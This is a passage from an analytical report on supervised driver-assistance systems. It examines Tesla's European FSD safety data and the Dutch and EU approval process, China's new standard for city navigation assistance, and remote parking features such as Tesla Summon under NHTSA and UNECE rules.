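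The European figures are even less reassuring. Tesla trained its European test drivers to intervene as little as possible, so their results come closer to measuring how the car performs without supervision. FSD's advantage disappeared on local roads, but this finding rests on only 37 activations in about 54,000 miles and more than one software version, so the true rate could be well above or below that of hand-driven cars. Tesla acknowledges the exception in its detailed results, but its summary gives reductions of 77% to 97% in Europe. That range excludes both the local-road result and the 70% reduction Tesla calculates for urban collector roads.

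#### What Tesla could not control for

Tesla says its comparison doesn't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as "observational associations", not as proof that FSD reduces crashes. Sorting the miles by type of road removes some of these differences, but two trips on the same street can still differ greatly in risk.

Suppose driving at night is three times as risky per mile. If people drive 25% of their manual miles at night but only 10% of their FSD miles, FSD will appear 20% safer even if it prevents no crashes. Drivers could add to this effect by switching FSD off in heavy rain or at complicated intersections. Together, such differences could plausibly explain much of the 40% on local roads, but they would be less likely to explain all of the 69% on arterials.

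Drivers choose where to use FSD. Local roads made up 4.3% of its North American miles in 2025, compared with 11% of the miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The FSD cars also all had Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla states no such restriction for the comparison cars.

A randomised trial would be more conclusive than any further adjustment. Tesla could offer a free month of FSD to a randomly chosen half of a large group of owners and compare all crashes in both groups, whether or not FSD was on.

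#### The car and its supervisor

Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and the driver together. Tesla itself attributes the low crash rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary. In the terms used earlier, the crash rate depends on q × r, where q is how often the system fails and r is the share of those failures that the driver misses, so neither can be worked out from the crash rate alone.

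Drivers using FSD on local roads crash 40% less than people driving by hand, but this combined rate hides how often the system fails. If every FSD crash began as a system failure, and drivers caught nine in ten failures that would otherwise have led to a crash, the car without a driver would crash about six times as often as a person driving by hand. These assumptions are only illustrative, since other drivers cause some of the crashes.

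The combined figure is the right one for deciding whether to allow a supervised system, because it measures the system as people will use it. It also supports Tesla's case that the American results come from drivers with their hands off the wheel, and from a system that evidently changes lanes soon after warnings. Tesla reports that its results off the highway improved from one year to the next, so growing complacency has not outweighed better software so far. But the combined figure can't show how much of the safety depends on the monitoring, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a regulator relaxed the monitoring.

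Tesla's European tests provide less evidence of FSD's safety than their size suggests. FSD covered more than 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla blamed on the system's performance. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one in about 264,000 miles, and many people drive that far without a serious crash.

The tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more useful for judging what a driver has to supervise. FSD passed 99.2% of the intersection tests and 98.9% of the roundabout tests, and Tesla says none of the failures was safety-critical. At the intersection failure rate, someone who crosses 20 intersections a day would see a failure about once every six days. That may be often enough to remind drivers that the system makes mistakes, but if the mistakes are always harmless, drivers could also learn to wait and see what the car does before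 intervening.

### The senators' criticism

In June 2026, U.S. senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims that FSD is several times safer than a human driver. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) relies on a Reuters investigation and concerns Tesla's public statistics in the United States, not its European application. Tesla does not appear to have replied publicly, but the European data address some of the senators' points.

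The senators object that Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes many milder crashes. They also object that it compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet. Both are serious flaws in an advertisement, but neither applies in the same way to the European comparison, which is between Teslas and other Teslas.

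Another objection is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the 5 seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a bad manoeuvre and crashed 8 seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. Such delays are probably uncommon, since the danger usually peaked within a second or two in the recorded takeovers described earlier. If Tesla used the 5-second window in Europe, this would have made FSD look slightly better and manual driving slightly worse.

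The senators also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. This would affect both Teslas using FSD and manually driven ones, so it may not change the ratio much unless FSD's crashes tend to be more severe. An independent body with access to the raw records could check both points.

### The Dutch approval

Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, for approval of FSD. In November 2025, after Tesla posted about the application on X, RDW said they had agreed on a schedule for Tesla to show in February 2026 that FSD met the standards. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026).

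Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, according to Dutch News' *Dutch are first in EU to approve Tesla’s FSD driver support tech* (2026). They must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching the system on, Popa reports. The tutorial and quiz are worthwhile, although most of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish track had probably received classroom training too.

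The European version monitors drivers more strictly than the American one, and RDW must check any significant software update in advance, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). An early customer called the monitoring "strict, but supple". The advance check is a major difference from the United States, where Tesla could loosen its monitoring and leave drivers to discover the change.

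RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs itself, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It compared FSD test cars driven in Europe with recent Teslas without FSD, rather than relying on data from American roads. But the test cars had covered only 1.8 million kilometres, too little to compare rates of serious crashes, so RDW must have relied largely on other measures.

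RDW's description of the result became more cautious. In its statement on the approval, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its continuous strict monitoring. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe". Both statements compare FSD with other assistance systems, not with careful manual driving, and both base the safety case on the monitoring.

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system approved, "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident there. The cars also averaged only about 600 kilometres each, which gives drivers little time to become complacent. RDW has asked Tesla for monthly instead of yearly reports, so it should learn sooner if things get worse.

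Outsiders can't check much of this. RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, and Popa reports that Tesla asked in 2024 for the assessment to be kept confidential.

### Recognition, a new name and stricter monitoring

By September 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had recognised the Dutch approval without doing their own tests, according to Popa. In June, Finland's Traficom was still assessing how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions. By November, Finland and nine other countries had recognised the approval, according to *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, a UA.News summary of an Electrek article.

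Tesla also had to choose a name that fits what the system does, so the European version is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW says the name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. UNECE's rules forbid carmakers from misleading customers about a system's level of automation. "Assisted" describes the driver's job much better than "Full Self-Driving", though a name is unlikely to change the habits of someone whose car has driven well for months.

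The update that RDW approved in November warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where the law allows such speeds. A driver who is distracted during a manoeuvre now gets a full violation. RDW said there were other measures against misuse but did not describe them. It tested the software on its own track and on public roads and found no negative effects. Tesla sends the update over the air to cars with its Hardware 4 computer.

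The manoeuvre rule partly addresses the problem with Tesla's third request. UNECE's standard rule prevents the car from starting the manoeuvre if the driver is inattentive. A violation under the manoeuvre rule comes too late to prevent anything in that manoeuvre, but it may make the driver watch the next one. This can work only if violations lead to a penalty drivers dislike, such as the temporary lockout that RDW requires for persistent inattention. There is still little evidence that lockouts change drivers' behaviour.

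Counting distraction more heavily during manoeuvres is still a good idea, because it makes the monitoring stricter when the car is doing something risky. But it does not obviously help when a car drives straight through a red light, since UNECE does not define that as a manoeuvre. Tesla has not said publicly whether its software uses a broader definition.

The update also requires the driver to scroll a wheel upwards as a separate confirmation before setting a maximum speed above the displayed limit, and a speed-limit sign pulses red while the car is speeding. This makes speeding the driver's decision, but a speeding driver still has less time to react to a pedestrian.

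### The objections and the EU vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC raised serious concerns about systems that combine hands-free use with system-initiated manoeuvres. It already considered the 02 series of amendments worrying, and noted that FSD appeared to go beyond them. The most likely difference is hands-free driving on ordinary streets, since the published summary of the 02 series mentions system-initiated manoeuvres there but not hands-free driving.

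ETSC also questioned RDW's statement that using the system correctly contributes positively to road safety. That statement covers only correct use, and almost any Level 2 system is safe with a driver who never stops watching. A regulator needs to know how safe the system is with the drivers who actually buy it. RDW can fairly reply that its monthly data will show this and that it has already tightened the monitoring once, but some of the evidence will then come from people who share the road with the system and never agreed to take part.

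The member states vote in the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. On 1 December 2026, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said the vote might take place at the committee's meeting on 15 December. Recognition by individual countries is a weak guide to the result. The six countries that allowed the system in September have about 42 million people, less than a tenth of the EU's population. A vote of this kind normally needs the support of countries with at least 65% of the population.

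If the committee accepts Tesla's exemptions for the whole EU, other carmakers will have a strong reason to ask for the same ones. Mercedes-Benz, for example, still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in town.

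## China's safety standard for city navigation assistance

Chinese carmakers already sell many cars that can drive themselves through city streets under the driver's supervision, while the EU is still deciding how widely to allow such systems. This feature, called city navigation assistance, follows a route, changes lanes, stops for lights and makes turns. Carmakers often market it as Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a label that also covers highway versions. In 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, and more than 30% had NOA, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Gasgoo doesn't separate city from highway versions, and its figures count cars that have the feature, not how often drivers use it.

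China's mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced it on 2 July 2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). The clauses discussed here come from the draft issued for comment in September 2025, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (MIIT, 2025). A companion document, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (MIIT, 2025), explains the draft. The ministry consulted the public again for a week in April 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems*), so the final text may differ in its details.

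### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. According to the log Xiaomi published, the car was using navigation assistance at 116 km/h as it approached roadworks that closed its lane and sent traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier 2 to 4 seconds after the warning. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, a distance it would cover in 2 seconds at that speed. The driver therefore had between 0 and 2 seconds after the warning to start braking in time to stop.

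On 16 April, the ministry told carmakers to test combined assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating what it can do. The instructions covered combined assistance in general, so they applied to city systems too.

The drafting group started work in January 2024, before the crash, so the crash can't have prompted the standard. It may have added urgency, since the group wrote its first complete draft in late April 2025, about four weeks after the crash. In its notes, the ministry blames a series of accidents on inadequate systems and on drivers misusing them, but doesn't name any of the accidents. It says some of the test scenarios come from typical accidents. One is a night-time diversion around temporary roadworks, much like the one in Anhui, and it applies to city systems as well as highway ones.

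### Which systems may work on a city street

The standard covers three classes of system, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Basic single-lane systems keep the car in its lane, basic multi-lane systems also change lanes when the driver starts the manoeuvre, and navigation systems can do more. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, notes that the standard does not cover parking assistance.

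The ministry's draft allows the two basic classes to activate only on expressways, including urban ones. Only a navigation system may operate on other roads, where it must at least be able to drive straight through an intersection, which includes responding to traffic lights and stop lines.

| | Expressways | All other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Systems allowed | All three classes | Navigation systems only |
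| Least a navigation system must do | Keep its lane, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond | The same, plus drive straight through intersections |
| Conditions the maker must address | Include ramps and toll stations | Include traffic lights, intersections, roundabouts and cyclists |
| Emergency stop for an unresponsive driver | Must be able to change lanes if the system can propose or start lane changes | May stop in its own lane |
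| Limits on hands and gaze | Same | Same |

This rule is close to the safeguard that the NTSB asked Tesla and other carmakers to add in 2017. Under it, Autopilot as it was in 2019 could not have switched on along US 441 or Card Sound Road. The rule would also bar Rivian's hands-free system from working on ordinary streets, because the system doesn't stop for red lights.

The standard requires a car that handles roundabouts to be able to enter, go around and leave them. To pass a stopped vehicle, the car may use the oncoming lane only if it has enough room and time to get back. The Mercedes-Benz that pulled out around a bus in San Francisco would have broken that rule.

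The car must also keep the assistance off when it detects that it is outside its ODD. If it leaves the ODD while driving, it should tell the driver to take control and should withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. In one test, a car whose maker excludes rain from the ODD drives into artificial rain of 10 mm an hour, and testers record whether it tells the driver to take control.

All of this depends on the car detecting the boundary. Carmakers have to list the boundaries that their cars can't detect and explain why the system is still safe. The ministry's notes give the example of heavy dust. A car may not be able to measure visibility, but it can keep the system off when something covers its sensors or it detects too little of the lane markings. That is sensible, but NHTSA is investigating Tesla because its software seems to have missed such signs in glare and dust.

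### Hands, eyes and lockouts

The ministry's draft doesn't allow hands-free driving on any road. Otherwise, its limits on hands-off time match those in UN Regulation No 171. The first request to hold the wheel must come within 5 seconds of the driver letting go, or within 10 if the driver is watching the road.

The 5-second gaze limit is also the same. The first reminder to look at the road must include a sound or vibration, which is an improvement on the first reminders in the month-long Tesla study because someone reading a phone may not notice a silent message on the screen. As in Europe, a 0.2-second look back at the road is enough, but the Chinese monitoring clauses set no limit on repeated short glances.

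The system must lock the driver out for at least 30 minutes after any of these:

- one emergency stop because the driver didn't respond
- two instructions to take control after the driver ignored the stronger gaze reminder
- three stronger reminders, for hands or gaze, within 30 minutes

A half-hour lockout would outlast many city commutes, so it should be much more of a nuisance than the lockouts George McGee cleared in 2.5 minutes on average. But the draft ties the rule to a single ignition cycle, and it isn't clear whether restarting the car would end the lockout. A driver can also look at a phone for more than 5 seconds, look up at the first sound and go back to the phone without ever getting a stronger reminder. Drivers in the Tesla study learned to avoid stronger reminders in much the same way, using the steering wheel.

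Each time the car starts, it must check by biometrics or an account login that the driver has completed training. At least once every 30 days, while the car is stationary, the driver must also use two separate actions to confirm that they have read and understood the instructions. An untrained relative using the owner's login would presumably pass the training check.

Another rule is meant to make drivers more willing to intervene. If the driver brakes and the car slows by no more than 30 km/h within 2 seconds, the system may resume by itself. According to the ministry's notes, drivers may hesitate to brake if braking always switches the system off. This is risky on a city street because the car may accelerate back to its set speed. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian the system hasn't detected and releases the pedal too early, the car could move towards that pedestrian again.

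### A driver looks at a phone before an intersection

Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h on a city street has one hand on the wheel and starts reading a message. The ministry's draft sets these deadlines for the car to act. Carmakers may set shorter ones.

| Time since the driver looked down | Distance covered | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 69 m | Show a reminder to look at the road, with a sound or vibration |
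| 8 seconds | 111 m | Make the reminder stronger |
| 13 seconds | 181 m | Tell the driver to take control of the steering at once |
| 23 seconds | 319 m | Begin an emergency stop with the hazard lights on |

The last figure follows the wording of the clause, but a worked example in the ministry's notes could also mean 18 seconds, counted from the stronger reminder instead of the instruction to take control.

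Under the Chinese draft, a car may not begin a manoeuvre while it is giving the driver an attention reminder, except to avoid a collision. The draft counts driving straight across an intersection as a manoeuvre, which UN Regulation No 171 does not. The car therefore may not start to cross during a reminder, even on a green light.

If the driver looks down 100 metres before the stop line, the reminder is due about 31 metres before the line. The car can still stop at the line by braking at just over 3 m/s². The clause prohibits the car from starting to cross but doesn't explicitly require it to stop. Stopping at a green light could surprise the driver behind, as with Tesla's traffic-light feature in 2020, and the draft also tells carmakers to avoid stopping without good reason.

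If the driver looks down 50 metres before the line, the car reaches it 3.6 seconds later. No reminder is due yet, so the car may cross. After 5 seconds, it has almost reached the far side of an intersection 20 metres wide. Nobody has supervised the crossing, and the car has complied with every limit. The same happens whenever the driver looks down within the last 69 metres.

If the driver has already had both hands off the wheel for 6 seconds while watching the road, the car must ask the driver to put their hands back on it as soon as they look at the phone. Unfortunately, that first request only has to be visual.

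The car has to stop by itself at a red light, and the driver can then read the phone freely because the limits apply only above 10 km/h. When the light turns green and the car pulls away at 2 m/s², it passes 10 km/h after 1.4 seconds. The clause doesn't clearly rule out starting the 5-second count at that point. If the carmaker does so, the first reminder comes about 41 metres past the stop line, beyond most intersections.

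The standard relies on the car to handle the intersection correctly in the seconds before the first reminder, so its tests of the car are at least as important as its limits on the driver.

### What the tests can detect

The ministry's notes list 46 track tests, 16 of which testers repeat in the dark if the system works at night. Most of the track tests take place at the highest speed the driver can set, which might be 80 km/h for a city system. Testers also drive for 72 hours on public roads for each of the two road types.

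In the traffic-light test, the signal turns yellow when the car is about 100 metres from the stop line and red 3 seconds later. At a crossroads without working signals, the car has to turn left while another vehicle crosses from the left at 40 km/h. At a roundabout, it has to avoid one vehicle coming round at 15 km/h and another stopped at the next entrance, then leave by the second or third exit. Other tests involve scooters, bicycles, a child crossing at an intersection, and a child or cyclist who comes out from behind a vehicle.

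A car passes these collision tests even if emergency braking prevents the crash. That is a reasonable way to test the whole car, but a pass doesn't prove that the navigation system detected the child. A system that can't turn at intersections also skips the test in which a child crosses there, but it must still take the tests with a hidden child.

Testers run each test only once. A system that fails one run in 20, for example, would have about a 9% chance of passing 46 independent tests, so the tests should catch poor systems. But a system that fails one run in 1,000 would pass them all more than 95% of the time. For someone who crosses 20 intersections a day, that failure rate could still mean a failure about every seven weeks, which is rare enough for the driver to stop expecting one.

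The driver-monitoring tests are easier. At least three adults without glasses, hats or masks take their hands off the wheel, close their eyes or do both, on a straight road with no intersection, at 60 km/h or more. Closed eyes are probably easier to detect than a glance at a phone held near the top of the wheel, which Ford's camera missed in Philadelphia.

### Comments from the industry

In May and June 2025, the drafting group asked 137 organisations in its driver-assistance working group for comments and received 1,764 from 64 of them. But the ministry's notes record no major disagreements and don't reproduce the comments or the replies, so it is unclear what carmakers and researchers objected to or how far the final text addresses their objections. Caixin lists user training and data recording among the subjects of the final standard, so it keeps those requirements in some form.

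The group changed some test settings after trying them on six car models from six companies. It also allowed for the time carmakers need, which it estimated at three months to a year for software changes and about two years for new hardware such as data recorders. Under the draft timetable, newly approved models must meet all the rules except those on data recording from 1 January 2027, and the data-recording rules from 1 January 2028. Models already approved get an extra year for each step. The system must not switch on unless its recorder is ready, so the recorders could help settle disputes like the one over the Fairfield crash.

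The ministry can keep a model that fails the standard off the market. But the timetable applies to model approvals, so cars already on the road will presumably keep their current reminders and lockouts unless the carmaker sends an update.

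## Parking lots: supervising from the seat and from a phone

China's new standard does not cover parking assistance, and the European gaze limits start at speeds above walking pace, but a driver whose car parks itself still has to supervise it. ISO's standard for partly automated parking (2023) describes two arrangements. In one, the driver supervises from the driver's seat. In the other, a "remote driver", who may be standing outside, supervises while keeping the car in sight.

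### Looking behind while the car reverses

A driver backing out of a space has to check both mirrors, both sides and the area behind the car. A gaze monitor that counts looking ahead as attention would treat most of these checks as inattention. The San Antonio driver was looking at the centre screen instead of the highway, but in reverse that screen usually shows the rear camera's picture and is often the best place to look. A driver who turns to look through the rear window may also hide their eyes from a camera mounted in front of them, which then can't distinguish this from turning to talk to a child in the back seat.

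The rear camera matters because the driver sits far from the back of the car. Suppose a car backs out at 3 km/h from between two vans that end level with its rear bumper, and the driver's eyes are 2.5 metres ahead of that bumper. The bumper enters the aisle about 3 seconds before the driver can see past the vans, and a pedestrian walks about 4 metres in that time. The camera on the bumper shows the view along the aisle almost as soon as the bumper enters it.

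Even a careful driver can't watch every direction at once. A driver who checks four directions in turn, for 0.7 seconds each, leaves every direction unwatched for 2.1 seconds at a time. In that time the car moves about 1.75 metres.

UNECE's parking rules therefore place more demands on the car's sensors than on the driver's attention. UN Regulation No 79, on steering equipment, limits automatic steering for parking to 10 km/h (UNECE, 2019). If the system also controls the accelerator or brakes, the car must be able to detect obstacles, including pedestrians, and stop immediately to avoid hitting them. The driver must switch the system on deliberately and be able to switch it off at any time, but these clauses don't require the car to check the driver's hands or gaze.

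The rules are less clear for a city-street system that starts its trip by backing out of a space. The text of UN Regulation No 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires sensors with enough range to the front, side and rear for any manoeuvre the car makes. The ban on starting a manoeuvre with a disengaged driver has no minimum speed, unlike the eyes-on requests. Manufacturers could count the mirrors and the rear camera's picture as relevant to driving while the car is in reverse. They don't seem to have published whether their systems do this, or monitor gaze at all at walking speed.

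A better monitor would check that the driver had looked both ways and behind before the car backed out. IIHS accepts a similar over-the-shoulder glance for lane changes. Some drivers would find the check tedious, but it would at least encourage the right behaviour.

### Summon, from 12 metres to 475

Tesla's Summon moves the car while its user stands outside, with nobody needed in the driver's seat. *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones* (Hetzner, 2025) called it a "driverless car feature", but Tesla classes Summon as Level 2, so the person holding the phone has to supervise the car.

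The basic version only moves the car straight into or out of a space. In an older edition of Tesla's *Model X Owner's Manual*, the limit was 12 metres. Owners could turn off the requirement to hold down a button, and American owners who did so could also use the key as the remote. With that requirement off, the user had to press a button to stop the car, so a distracted user would let it keep going.

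Smart Summon, the next version, steered the car through a parking lot to the user. According to a later edition of Tesla's *Model X Owner's Manual*, it worked within 65 metres of the phone and could move the car about 145 metres. The user had to hold down a button in the app, and the session ended if the phone lost its connection. Tesla told users they "must maintain a clear line of sight" to the car.

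Tesla replaced Smart Summon with Actually Smart Summon in 2024. The *Summon* page of Tesla's American manual gives a range of 85 metres and a maximum journey of 475 metres. The app now shows live video from some of the car's cameras. In an early test that InsideEVs described, the car could back out of a space but couldn't park itself, so it pulled to the right, stopped and switched on its hazard lights.

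Tesla now describes a direct line of sight as "recommended", although the checklist for starting a session still requires one. The weaker wording encourages users to rely on the video, which shows only part of the surroundings. Tesla also warns that the cameras have blind spots near the front fenders and that the car may miss low kerbs and very narrow objects.

When the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict where Autopilot could operate, Tesla argued that operational design domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems. But Tesla does disable Actually Smart Summon on public roads. The basic version of Summon still works there, and Tesla advises "extreme caution" when using it.

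### Holding a button to keep the car moving

Actually Smart Summon requires the user to hold a button throughout, which has an advantage over a torque check on a steering wheel. If the user drops the phone or it loses its connection, the session ends. Releasing the button is also probably quicker than moving a foot to a brake pedal.

Holding the button is weak evidence of attention, however. A user can keep a thumb on the screen while talking to a friend.

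The command also has to reach the car. Tesla warns of a "slight delay" between releasing the button and stopping, depending on the connection, but gives no figure. Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds, the user takes 1 second to react, and the car is moving at 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second:

distance before braking = 2.2 × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 3.3 m

Hard braking adds another 0.3 metres. In the earlier example of a child 3 metres from the car, a seated driver who reacted in 1 second would stop about half a metre short. With the phone user supervising, the car would hit the child before it started to brake. Someone watching the video might do worse because the picture can also arrive late, and another half-second would bring the distance travelled before braking to 4.4 metres.

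Even at lower speeds, a user who waits until a scrape looks likely will often be too late to stop a car leaving a tight space. At 2 km/h, the car travels 0.8 metres in the same 1.5 seconds, which is more than the gap between many parked cars. The gap is also hard to judge from a distance. Half a metre looks about two-thirds as wide as the full moon from 85 metres away, and 14 times wider than that from 6 metres.

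### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation of Summon on 6 January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites one complaint and at least three media reports of crashes involving Actually Smart Summon. In each of these crashes, the car failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. It also cites 12 complaints about similar crashes with the older Smart Summon.

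Several users alleged that they had too little time to prevent the crash. Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the federal reporting order, but this was weak evidence of safety because the order covers publicly accessible roads and Tesla intends the feature for private property.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) asked Tesla about connection delays, the fisheye view in the app, and how long before each impact the user had released the button. Those times would help separate users who reacted too late from users who let go promptly but whose cars didn't stop in time. NHTSA's closing summary doesn't include the release times.

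NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no reported injuries, when it closed the investigation on 3 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked vehicles and short bollards, typically early in a session. The app didn't give users a complete 360-degree view, which made it harder to tell whether the car was about to hit something, for example when it was reversing close to a kerb.

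In three crashes that NHTSA describes, the user never told the car to stop. One car drove into a gate arm at a garage exit. The other two drove through snowy parking lots with their forward cameras partly or fully covered and hit parked vehicles. The software hadn't detected the blockage, although the users could have seen it in the app.

The snow crashes are a good argument for requiring a direct view of the car. When a user supervises through the car's own cameras, snow on a lens can obscure the surroundings from both the software and the user, much as low sun can on the road. A user looking directly at the car still has an independent view, at least of the side facing them.

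Tesla sent owners six software updates. Four in January 2025 dealt with blocked cameras, one in February improved the response to moving gates, and one in November added object detections from a separate neural network. As NHTSA describes them, all six improved the car's perception. None gave users a fuller view, shortened the signal delay or reduced the range. Users should therefore have to intervene less often, but intervening is as hard as before.

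NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, occurring in "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions. Closing it was a reasonable judgement about priorities, since the same office was investigating FSD crashes that had killed and injured people. NHTSA also noted that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

The low crash rate per session is less reassuring because sessions are short. If there were two million sessions, the 97 known crashes would come to one in about 20,600. At an assumed average of 50 metres per session, that is one crash per 1,000 kilometres or so. The rate would be lower if there were more sessions or longer ones, and higher if some scrapes went unreported. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the number of sessions and the distance covered confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate accurately. A fair comparison with manual parking would also require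 knowing how often people hit bollards and gates when they park by hand.

The absence of injuries is encouraging, but with only 97 crashes, the true share of such crashes that injure someone could still be as high as 3%.

### Six metres under the UN rules

UNECE allows remote parking under much tighter limits. The Irish version of Tesla's *Summon* describes the same feature with a range of 6 metres instead of 85.

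| | Tesla's American version | Tesla's Irish version | UN Regulation No 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the phone | 85 m to start; pauses beyond 100 m and ends beyond 105 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Greatest distance travelled | 475 m | 20 m | No limit in the parking clauses |
| Speed limit | 5 km/h when more than 85 m away | 1 km/h when close to 6 m away | 10 km/h |
| When the user lets go | Stops after a slight delay | Stops after a slight delay | Must stop immediately |
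| When the signal fails | Session ends | Session ends | Must stop immediately |

UNECE doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. The Irish speed limit makes the delay matter less, since a car at 1 km/h covers only about 0.4 metres in 1.5 seconds. The car must also stop if anyone opens a door or the trunk, and the user can't steer it or set its acceleration from the phone. Hong Kong requires remote parking systems to meet the UN rules or an equivalent standard and, according to its Transport Department, caps the distance travelled at 12 metres.

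The six-metre limit makes it easier for the owner to see what the car is about to hit, but it rules out most of the uses Tesla promotes. An Irish owner can use the feature to get a car out of a tight space, but not to bring it across a parking lot to the shop door.

Carmakers and suppliers want UNECE to raise the range limit for remote parking to 15 metres. They argue that inaccurate radio measurements leave a usable range of only 2 or 3 metres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, and that a longer range would reduce blind areas. Someone who steps back can see more of the space around the car, but a small child beside the far side would still be hidden.

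At a UNECE working-party meeting in May 2026, experts recalled that the existing range limit was based on the need for a line of sight. Canada's expert asked for more data and raised possible misuse, and Norway's expert pointed to obstacles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*. The industry had also argued that longer ranges were already in use in large markets without identified safety problems, but China's expert said the justification described the situation in China inaccurately. The working party didn't adopt the change but agreed to review a revised proposal.

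UNECE has been more flexible about the button. In 2021, its member countries voted 34 to 0, with one abstention, to accept the driver's continuous movement as an alternative to continuous pressing (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2021). Walking along with the car is better evidence that a driver is following what it is doing than keeping a thumb on a screen.

However, it becomes less obvious how to stop the car. During the discussions, Britain's expert asked how drivers would be sure to know, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021). People often jump back when startled, and a badly designed system might treat that movement as permission to continue. A later amendment, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026), requires these systems to recognise a "simple and obvious action" for switching them off.

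### Garages that need no supervisor

In driverless valet parking, no driver supervises the car. The driver gets out at a drop-off area and leaves, and the car drives itself to a space. In late 2022, Germany's vehicle authority approved a Level 4 system from Mercedes-Benz and the supplier Bosch for a garage at Stuttgart Airport. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the route and guide the car, which stops if something gets in its way.

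Fixed sensors can cover places hidden from both the car's sensors and a person with a phone, such as the far side of a pillar. The operator also knows the garage's layout in advance, which makes the ODD far easier to enforce than on a city street. But the system needs a compatible car and an equipped building, and the 2022 approval covered only that one garage. The cost of equipping a building may be worth it for a busy airport garage, but it is harder to justify for a small supermarket parking lot, where drivers will have to keep supervising.
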